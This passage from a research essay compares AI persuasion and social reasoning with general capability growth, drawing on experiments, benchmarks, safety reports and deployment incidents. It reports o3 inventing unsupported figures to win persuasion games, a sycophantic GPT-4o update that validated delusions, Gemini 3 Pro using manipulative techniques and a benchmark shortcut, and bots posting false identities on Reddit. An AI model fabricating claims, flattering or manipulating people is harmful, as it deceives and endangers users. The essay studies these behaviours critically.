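Two of the published conversations show the difference. In one, o3 praised A in its first three messages for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask what the bot valued until the fourth, when it learned that the bot disliked both. It then made up a claim that A's effect on safety was more than three times as large as the others, and lost. In the other, a human persuader began by asking which proposal the bot favoured, then asked what it liked and disliked. The bot disliked everything on offer, and the human won by pointing out that C would increase one of those things while A would decrease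 it.

When people were the targets, o3 won more often than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. The researchers had excluded 182 games from the second experiment and 224 from the third because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. With those games included, o3's lead in the hidden condition of the third experiment also became significant. But its apparent benefit from seeing the target's values in that experiment shrank enough that chance could explain it, so the 94% figure, based on 18 games, deserves little weight.

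### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

Moore and colleagues tested whether o3 had started choosing better facts by calculating how the bot would have responded to the information revealed in each conversation between people and persuaders. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, neither o3 nor the human persuaders were winning by finding the two right facts. The facts o3 revealed would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, but o3 won 51%. The facts human persuaders revealed would also have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, but they won 34%.

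Some of the difference arose because the game counts agreement on a proposal that suits both people as persuasion. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, while a person could help the persuader without losing anything. The persuader's proposal was also often better for the target than the target's original choice. In the second experiment, 19% of people's choices were better for them than the bot's would have been, judged on all the facts, and almost none were worse.

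Human targets also volunteered what they wanted. In the second experiment, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition and still won half the games. If a target says early on that the health of the oceans matters most, the persuader doesn't need to ask. This could have helped o3 more than it helped human persuaders, because o3 was already better at using such information, as its 65% win rate against the bot in the revealed condition shows.

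But o3 also made things up. In a game about ocean energy, the persuader knew only whether each proposal would increase, decrease or not affect energy production, marine life and coastal income. When a target asked how proposal B would help marine life, o3 replied that 2% of the project's revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. It later put the risk to fish and birds at less than 0.01% of local stocks a year. Nothing in the game supported either number, but the target chose B. A win like this relies on deception, so it counts as manipulation.

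These inventions make it hard to tell whether volume explains o3's success as it seems to explain AI's lead over debaters. The number of facts revealed did not predict success in the second or third experiment, and in the second, longer messages were associated with slightly less success after controlling for other differences. But the count included only the game's nine facts, so it left out the kelp beds and the fish, which the study by Hackenburg and colleagues would have counted as checkable claims.

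### Whether expert persuasion came without mind reading

Together, the two studies suggest that AI reached expert-level persuasion without a human-like ability to work out what is in someone's mind. The debaters lost to a persuader that mainly said more, and o3 persuaded people while failing the test that required it to find out what its target thought. The small benefit of giving models a profile of the listener also supports this. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (UBC Science, University of British Columbia, 2025) describes a small experiment with similar results. Thirty-three participants pretended to be considering a decision such as going vegan or buying an electric car, and they found GPT-4 more persuasive than human persuaders. GPT-4 also made more arguments, but the humans were better at asking questions.

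The conclusion has a gap because no model took part in both main studies. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 and now several generations old, beat ordinary online participants, but nobody tested it against debaters or canvassers. The models that beat those experts never played the game with the bot. A newer model might win that game easily, in which case models could have gained expert persuasion and planning theory of mind at about the same time. The only evidence of a trend is that o3 did no better in the hidden condition than o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model.

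o3's failure against the bot is also hard to interpret. The bot used GPT-4o to detect facts and questions in each message, and in a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that contained facts and 3 of the 17 that contained questions. The bot may have missed some of what o3 told it or asked it. But the bot used the same detector with the human persuaders, and o3 did well with it in the revealed condition. A more serious possibility is that o3 understood that people have different values but had learned to expect them to state theirs without being asked. If so, a developer could probably correct that habit through training more easily than a missing ability.

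In the first experiment, human persuaders showed that they could work out what a target wanted and choose facts to match. With human targets they mostly did not do this, asking 1.6 questions per game in the second experiment and 1.3 in the third when the target's mind was hidden. If people also persuade one another largely without planning theory of mind, then AI's success without it is less surprising, and persuasion is not a good test of that skill.

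The evidence best supports the narrower claim that a model can be very persuasive in text but poor at finding out what a listener hasn't said. This would explain how models could persuade at expert level while still scoring below ordinary people on demanding belief tests. The AI that beat the debaters read every reply, and its answers to people's objections may have mattered as much as the number of claims it made, so the evidence doesn't show that models ignore the listener.

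To separate these explanations, researchers could have a model argue normally with one group and send each person in a second group replies the same model wrote for someone else on the same side of the issue, edited to fit the conversation. Both groups would receive the same number of claims, but only the first would receive answers to their own objections. If both groups changed their minds equally on average, the number of claims would be enough to explain the effect. If the first group moved much further, the model would be using information about each person, even if it never asked a question.

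## Social and other abilities compared in the same models

Most studies of social skill measure nothing else, so they can't show whether it outpaces general competence. A comparison requires scores on both social and general tests, preferably from the same models and the same period. Few researchers have collected both, but published scores for the same models can be paired. The result differs for each of the three meanings of "outpace".

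### Growth in log-odds

Log-odds make growth on two tests easier to compare, because a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 whatever the starting score. On FANToM, the test of who knows what in a conversation, the best strict score rose from GPT-4's 12.3% in late 2023 to the 67.4% that *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The gain is

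log(0.674 / 0.326) − log(0.123 / 0.877) = 0.73 + 1.96 ≈ 2.7.

ARC-AGI-2 is a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 3% in May 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from the ARC Prize organisation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That gain is

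log(0.958 / 0.042) − log(0.03 / 0.97) = 3.13 + 3.48 ≈ 6.6.

Scores on the social test rose by about 1.1 units a year over two and a half years, and scores on the puzzle test by about 4.4 units a year over a year and a half.

This pair of tests is weak evidence by itself. ARC-AGI-2's designers looked for puzzles that people could solve but the models of the time could not, and developers then competed publicly to solve them. Scores on such a test are likely to rise steeply. The result also depends on the choice of social test. From GPT-4o to o3, the scores that Gong and colleagues published rose by 0.65 units on HiToM and 0.13 on ToMBench, but fell slightly on ToMATO.

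The scoring method also changes the result. If FANToM's questions were scored one by one instead of in sets, the gain would fall to about 1.8 units, assuming accuracy rose from 81% to 96%, which is a rough estimate. Errors in the answer key have a smaller effect. If they capped scores at the graduate students' 87.5%, dividing both models' scores by that cap would raise the gain to 3.0 units.

The FANToM comparison also begins before reasoning models existed, while the ARC-AGI-2 comparison begins after. Progress on FANToM looks even slower when measured from an early reasoning model. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first, reached 44.4% on FANToM's strict score in the results that de Haan and colleagues compiled. Between its release in September 2024 and GPT-5.5's in April 2026, the gain was only about 1 unit, or 0.6 a year. The later test used a different grader and a smaller sample, so this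 rate is approximate.

A fairer comparison uses the same two models on both tests. In Huang and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4.1 by 1.8 units in economics but only barely at predicting individuals' answers. This is the clearest evidence that a social skill has grown more slowly, though it covers only one kind of prediction.

### A general index and the length of tasks

An index built from many benchmarks depends less on any one test. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

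By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had both reached 166, behind two other models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is close to what the trend since 2024 predicts.

Persuasion shows no such acceleration so far. AI's persuasive effect hardly changed over the seven months of Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, though a small gain could have gone undetected. The best index score rose from 150 to 162 in that time, almost as much as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

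Another measure of general competence is the length of the tasks models can complete. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

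METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. According to Cotra, it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

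These lengths are uncertain. Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the estimate is 40 hours, the true horizon might be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

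A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive, but all the recent growth is beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

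Conversations are short, which gave persuasion an advantage when models could manage only short tasks. That advantage matters much less for models that can work through a week of programming, so it is now a weaker reason to expect persuasion to arrive early.

The same update found that models did worse at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks, like a conversation with a stranger, have no answer that a computer can check. Social skill might therefore lag well behind coding while keeping pace with other skills that developers can't train by automatic scoring.

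General competence may now be growing faster because AI does part of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, social skill would also have to improve about twice as fast as before to keep up. Automated research could help less with social skill, because experiments on persuasion have to wait for human participants.

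### Which skill reached the human level first

Programming has the clearest date for AI reaching the human level. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the computer-checked version of the proof the next day. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*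 (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months.

Ordinary office work has been harder. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The first round used 11 tasks and six models, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A second round tested newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

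| Skill | People AI matched or beat | When |
|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | Best university team | September 2025 |
| Persuasion in text | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | By May 2026 |
| Olympiad mathematics | All but the few with perfect scores | July 2026 |
| Research mathematics | Experts who had not solved famous problems | Second half of 2026 |
| Tracking beliefs in conversation | Graduate students | Not by mid-2026 |
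| Epoch AI's office work | Its own employees | Not by November 2026 |

On these dates, AI achieved expert persuasion after contest programming but before research mathematics and ordinary office work. The comparison with office work fits Altman's forecast better than the comparison with programming does. But Altman forecast superhuman persuasion, and nobody has tested AI against the most persuasive people alive.

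AI may also have gained these skills before the contests that demonstrated them. Hackenburg and colleagues began their contests in October 2025, and AI was ahead from the first one. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had already shifted opinion by 11.8 points in the British experiments, more than the 8.3 points that elite debaters later managed. The topics and participants differed, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o would have beaten the debaters, but AI may have reached expert-level persuasion before the programming result.

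OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad, a year before the perfect scores. If a gold medal is the standard, olympiad mathematics also came before the persuasion contests. One can therefore support either order by choosing the comparison. Persuasion came before perfect olympiad scores and office work, but after gold-medal scores and programming contests.

The choice of test also matters for professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on difficult tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored only 12%. Yet Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. His definition leaves out dealing with other people, so a reader who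 adopts it could conclude that general intelligence has nearly arrived without knowing anything about the model's social skill.

Models remain below the human standard on one social skill, belief tracking, and one non-social skill, the work in Epoch AI's tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that social skills simply arrive early and technical skills late. Models have reached the human standard in typed persuasion and contest problems, where all the necessary material is in the prompt or the model's memory. Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather context and decide what matters. Belief tracking is an exception to this pattern, since models fall short even though FANToM supplies the whole conversation.

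### What a general factor leaves over

The third meaning of "outpace" is a surplus, a score higher than general competence predicts. Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in test scores a single general ability can explain. It begins with the correlations between tests and assumes that each model's standardised score z on a test follows

z = λg + u,

where g is the model's general ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and u is everything else. The general factor explains λ² of the variation on that test and leaves 1 − λ². Two tests with loadings λ₁ and λ₂ should have a correlation of λ₁ × λ₂, which is how the method works backwards from correlations to loadings.

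Suppose that coding and mathematics scores correlate at 0.81 across many models, and each correlates at 0.63 with scores on a social test. The loadings on a single general factor are then 0.9 for coding, 0.9 for mathematics and 0.7 for the social test, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The general factor explains 49% (0.7²) of the variation in social scores. If noise accounts for another 10%, the remaining 41% is specific to the social test, so a model can score much higher on that test than its general ability predicts.

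The single factor in *One Capability or Many?* can't show how much of the variation in social skill is unexplained by general ability, because the benchmarks used to calculate it didn't test social skill. Correlations between one social test and one other benchmark give a rougher estimate. Across only eight models, 12% of the variation in SimBench scores is unexplained by scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 77% is unexplained by scores in competition mathematics.

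General factors are also hard to interpret. Newer models usually have more computation, better data and more training of every kind than older ones, so two skills with nothing else in common would still improve together, and the analysis would find a strong general factor. Comparing models with about the same general ability avoids most of this problem.

Chen and colleagues' second American experiment on persuasion includes such a pair. The table shows their results, averaged over both prompts, next to Epoch AI's index.

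| Model | General index | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 18.7 |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 11.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 have the same general index, but Claude changed the minds of about 7 more people in every 100, so relative to the index Claude is strong at persuasion and Grok is weak. Across all four models, the correlation between the index and persuasion is about zero. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked above GPT-5.4 in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, although GPT-5.4's index is 12 points higher.

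Differences this large also occur in other skills. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, yet Claude scored 17 points higher in Hong's November test of office work. Scores also differ, though by less, among the skills that the index covers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 in software engineering despite a lower overall score. A third subject index, built from social tests, would show directly which models are better at social tasks than their overall scores suggest.

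Written tests of social reasoning seem to follow general competence more closely than persuasion does. Five of the best models on SoMBench, ZenGen's broad social test, also appear in Epoch AI's index. Their scores on the two correlate at about 0.7, which leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 3 points above what a straight line fitted to the five would predict, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly 4 below. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and all five are strong, which lowers the correlation. Including weaker models such as Qwen3-8B, which came last on SoMBench, would probably raise it.

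Whether models in general are more skilled socially than in other areas depends on how they compare with people in each. By mid-2026, the best models outperformed nearly everyone at contest programming, olympiad mathematics and typed persuasion, so their expert-level persuasion no longer stood out. It might have stood out in early 2025, if GPT-4o could already match debaters, because GPT-4o was well below the best students at mathematics.

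### Safety reports that test several risks

Developers sometimes test persuasion and technical skills in the same model before releasing it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation, cyberattacks, AI research and several other risks. For each risk, the company sets a critical capability level, at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards, and a lower alert threshold.

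The manipulation test had 610 participants in the United Kingdom. Some talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a given position and allowed to use manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, but the two models didn't differ significantly. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, with no sign that this made it more effective.

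The results for hacking were very different. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, enough to pass the alert threshold. It used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that require a complete attack in several stages. The general index rose by about 7 points from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro.

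The hacking test was much better at detecting improvement than the manipulation test, which may partly explain why hacking skill appears to have grown while manipulation stood still. Google DeepMind ran each hacking challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a small gain in skill can produce a large jump in the score. Over 100 attempts, a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 39% chance of solving a challenge, while one that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance.

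The manipulation test could easily have missed a gain of ordinary size. If the 421 participants in its chatbot group were divided equally between two models, and one model changed the minds of 40%, the other would have to change the minds of about 54% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the British experiments, ten times the computation added less than 2 points to the average shift in opinion. The two measures aren't interchangeable, but a 14-point difference between successive models would be very large. The result therefore rules out a sudden leap in manipulation but provides little evidence about steady growth. It is also a year old, and Gemini 4 Argon's general index is 13 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's.

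Shanghai AI Laboratory has published two reports of this kind, and they seem to disagree about persuasion. The second, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), summarises an experiment from the first in which models tried to change people's opinions on nine controversial topics. More capable models were clearly more persuasive, and weaker ones often hardened the views they were trying to change. In the second report's new experiments, the targets were other language models. The persuader tried to reverse the target's opinion in one experiment and to change its vote in the other. The table adds the general index for the six persuaders that have one.

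| Persuader | General index | Average opinion shift | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 2.69 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 5.21 | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 4.87 | 77.4% |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 3.62 | 79.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 143.9 | 3.97 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 3.25 | 87.5% |

Of the six models, the two most capable scored best and worst on both measures. Scores correlate with the index at about 0.1 for opinion shifts and −0.3 for votes, but six models are too few for either correlation to mean much. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 to avoid manipulating others, in which case its low scores reflect reluctance more than lack of skill. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between general reasoning and success at hacking challenges.

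The two reports are compatible if general competence matters mainly among less capable models, as it seemed to for Hackenburg and colleagues' short written messages. All the models in the table can argue coherently, and among such models post-training may matter more than differences in general competence. That would also explain the American results.

The new experiments are weaker evidence about people because a model and a person may give in for different reasons. Liu and colleagues think models yield too easily because developers train them to please users. When the researchers trained two small Qwen models to hold their ground, the average opinion shift fell by 62% in one and 49% in the other. The persuaders hadn't changed, so a high score in these experiments may be due as much to the target's compliance as to the persuader's skill.

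## Manipulation seen in deployed systems

Persuasion experiments measure what happens once a conversation has begun. They don't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary life, who has them, or how months of daily contact affect people. Real use provides some evidence on these points, but it rarely isolates the effect of a model's skill, because a system can also do a lot of harm by being cheap, always available, in repeated contact with people, or popular with vulnerable users.

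### Chatbots that agree too much

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

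The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of training Williams and colleagues had studied in simulation. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the few users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

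The update almost certainly changed the model's behaviour, because the problem appeared with the update and OpenAI fixed it by reverting to the earlier version. OpenAI's explanation is less certain, because several changes took effect at once. The number of people the update harmed is unknown.

Agreeing with a false belief takes little understanding of people, because the user has already stated the belief. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, was weak at mathematics and at tracking beliefs by the standards of the time. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them had acted on bad advice, that would have been 5,000 people.

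Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of serious problems in a given week. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. Clinicians also judged replies from GPT-4o and a new version of GPT-5 in deliberately difficult conversations. The last column of the table shows how much less often the new version gave undesirable replies.

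| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Reduction in undesirable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use chatbots too, and the estimates include no comparison with similar people who don't use them. People who are already lonely may also be more likely to become attached to ChatGPT.

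The estimates are also sensitive to false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 others would produce an estimate of 0.07%, but three in seven of its flags would be false alarms.

The comparison between versions of GPT-5 is more informative about skill. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August 2025 version behaved as OpenAI wanted 50% of the time and the new version 97%, according to an automated grader. General competence is unlikely to have changed nearly as much in two months, so the improvement probably came from training aimed at the problem. A more capable model therefore need not encourage more dependence. However, OpenAI was grading its own product by its own standards, and the clinicians who reviewed replies agreed with one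 another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Repeated contact with a model may matter more than the model's skill in any single reply. OpenAI has said its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations, but most persuasion experiments last only minutes. Whether ChatGPT caused particular injuries is for the courts to decide. OpenAI reports that a court has coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

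### Scams and influence operations

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a romance scam run from Cambodia against young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist then sent targets to the messaging app Telegram. There, human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate emotional messages that pressed the men to make larger and larger payments.

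The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI considers the targeted advertisements a key reason the scam attracted people. ChatGPT's clearest contribution was letting Chinese-speaking supervisors run a scam in Indonesian, which made the work cheaper. Nothing in the case shows that the model manipulated people better than an experienced human scammer would have.

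Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, provide a better test of how much the text itself matters. In one case from the same report, an operator linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and different accounts on X posted six of them. The most-viewed tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. Audience size is the most likely explanation for the gap because one model wrote all the tweets at the same time, but their wording differed, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

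OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a 1 means a campaign stayed within one community or platform, and a 6 means it led to a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. A 4 means it reached mainstream media. The table covers cases from the February report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

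| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybar content farm (February) | Social media posts | 3 | 57 to 150,000 views for one batch of tweets |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina (February) | Articles and comments | 4 | Some regional news sites, few reactions on Facebook |
| Two Chinese campaigns about American technology (June) | Comments and cartoons | 1 | Little or no engagement |
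| Iranian fake journalists (October) | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America (October) | Internal reports | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |

The operation with the highest rating depended heavily on people. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the front organisation's published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

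*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one fake recording, which claimed Bolivia's government was about to shut off the water in La Paz, led to an official denial. The denial shows that officials noticed the claim, but not how many people believed it. OpenAI rates campaigns by how far they spread, not by whether they changed anyone's opinion.

Producing more text doesn't guarantee an audience either. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help.

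### The Reddit experiment

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. For each post, models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best one in a knockout tournament.

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts. They analysed 478 after discarding those that had since disappeared. In the personalised condition, a model first guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

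| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Model fine-tuned on past successful replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers assigned posts at random to the three AI conditions, so comparing those conditions is sound. The comparison suggests that profiling people added little, as in the British experiments. The comparison with human users is weaker, because the human figure includes hurried replies, while the AI figure covers only the best of 16 drafts. But the generic and personalised replies had higher success rates than about 96% to 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders, so careless human replies can't explain the whole gap.

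The Decoder reports a lower success rate of about 8%, or 137 deltas from 1,783 comments. The comment total may include follow-up replies and comments on the discarded posts. The 8% rate is still more than twice the human rate, though replies may not be counted the same way in both. A delta also records only that someone acknowledged a change of view at the time, and the summary reports no later check on their opinion.

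Some of the success may have come from lying. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma. These claims were false, so they were manipulation as defined here. The public archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment, so outsiders can't tell how much the false identities helped.

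The forum's users had not consented to the experiment or the profiling, and some of the AI accounts had instructions to disregard ethical concerns. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers said that one of them checked every comment for harmful content. They told the forum's moderators only in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was withdrawn from public view.

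The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They persuaded people effectively even though they had no reasoning training and were far weaker than today's models at mathematics and long tasks. But the forum's users were unusually receptive, since they had asked strangers to argue with them.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to change users' political views without being asked. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, some participants who had used the ordinary version had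 one openly persuasive conversation on the same topic.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

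The effect was small partly because the assistant rarely mentioned basic income. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings, it did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw a mention. The two models behind the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were persuasive in direct conversations, shifting opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate experiment.

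Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Even among people who received a persuasive message, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The passages about basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the covert messages could be weeks old.

A company could push harder, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, participants were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. The experiment covered one little-discussed policy, and participants knew they were in a study. It also provides little evidence about emotional dependence, because a dependent user returns voluntarily and raises the sensitive subject unprompted.

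### Why incident counts can't show a scaling trend

It is tempting to count harmful incidents each year and see whether they rise as models improve. But the count depends on at least three things:

reported incidents = users × incidents per user × share of incidents reported.

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million in April 2025 to over 800 million in October, a factor of about 1.6. If press attention doubled the share of incidents reported over the same period, and a safer model halved the risk per user, the number of reported incidents would still rise by 60%, because 1.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.6.

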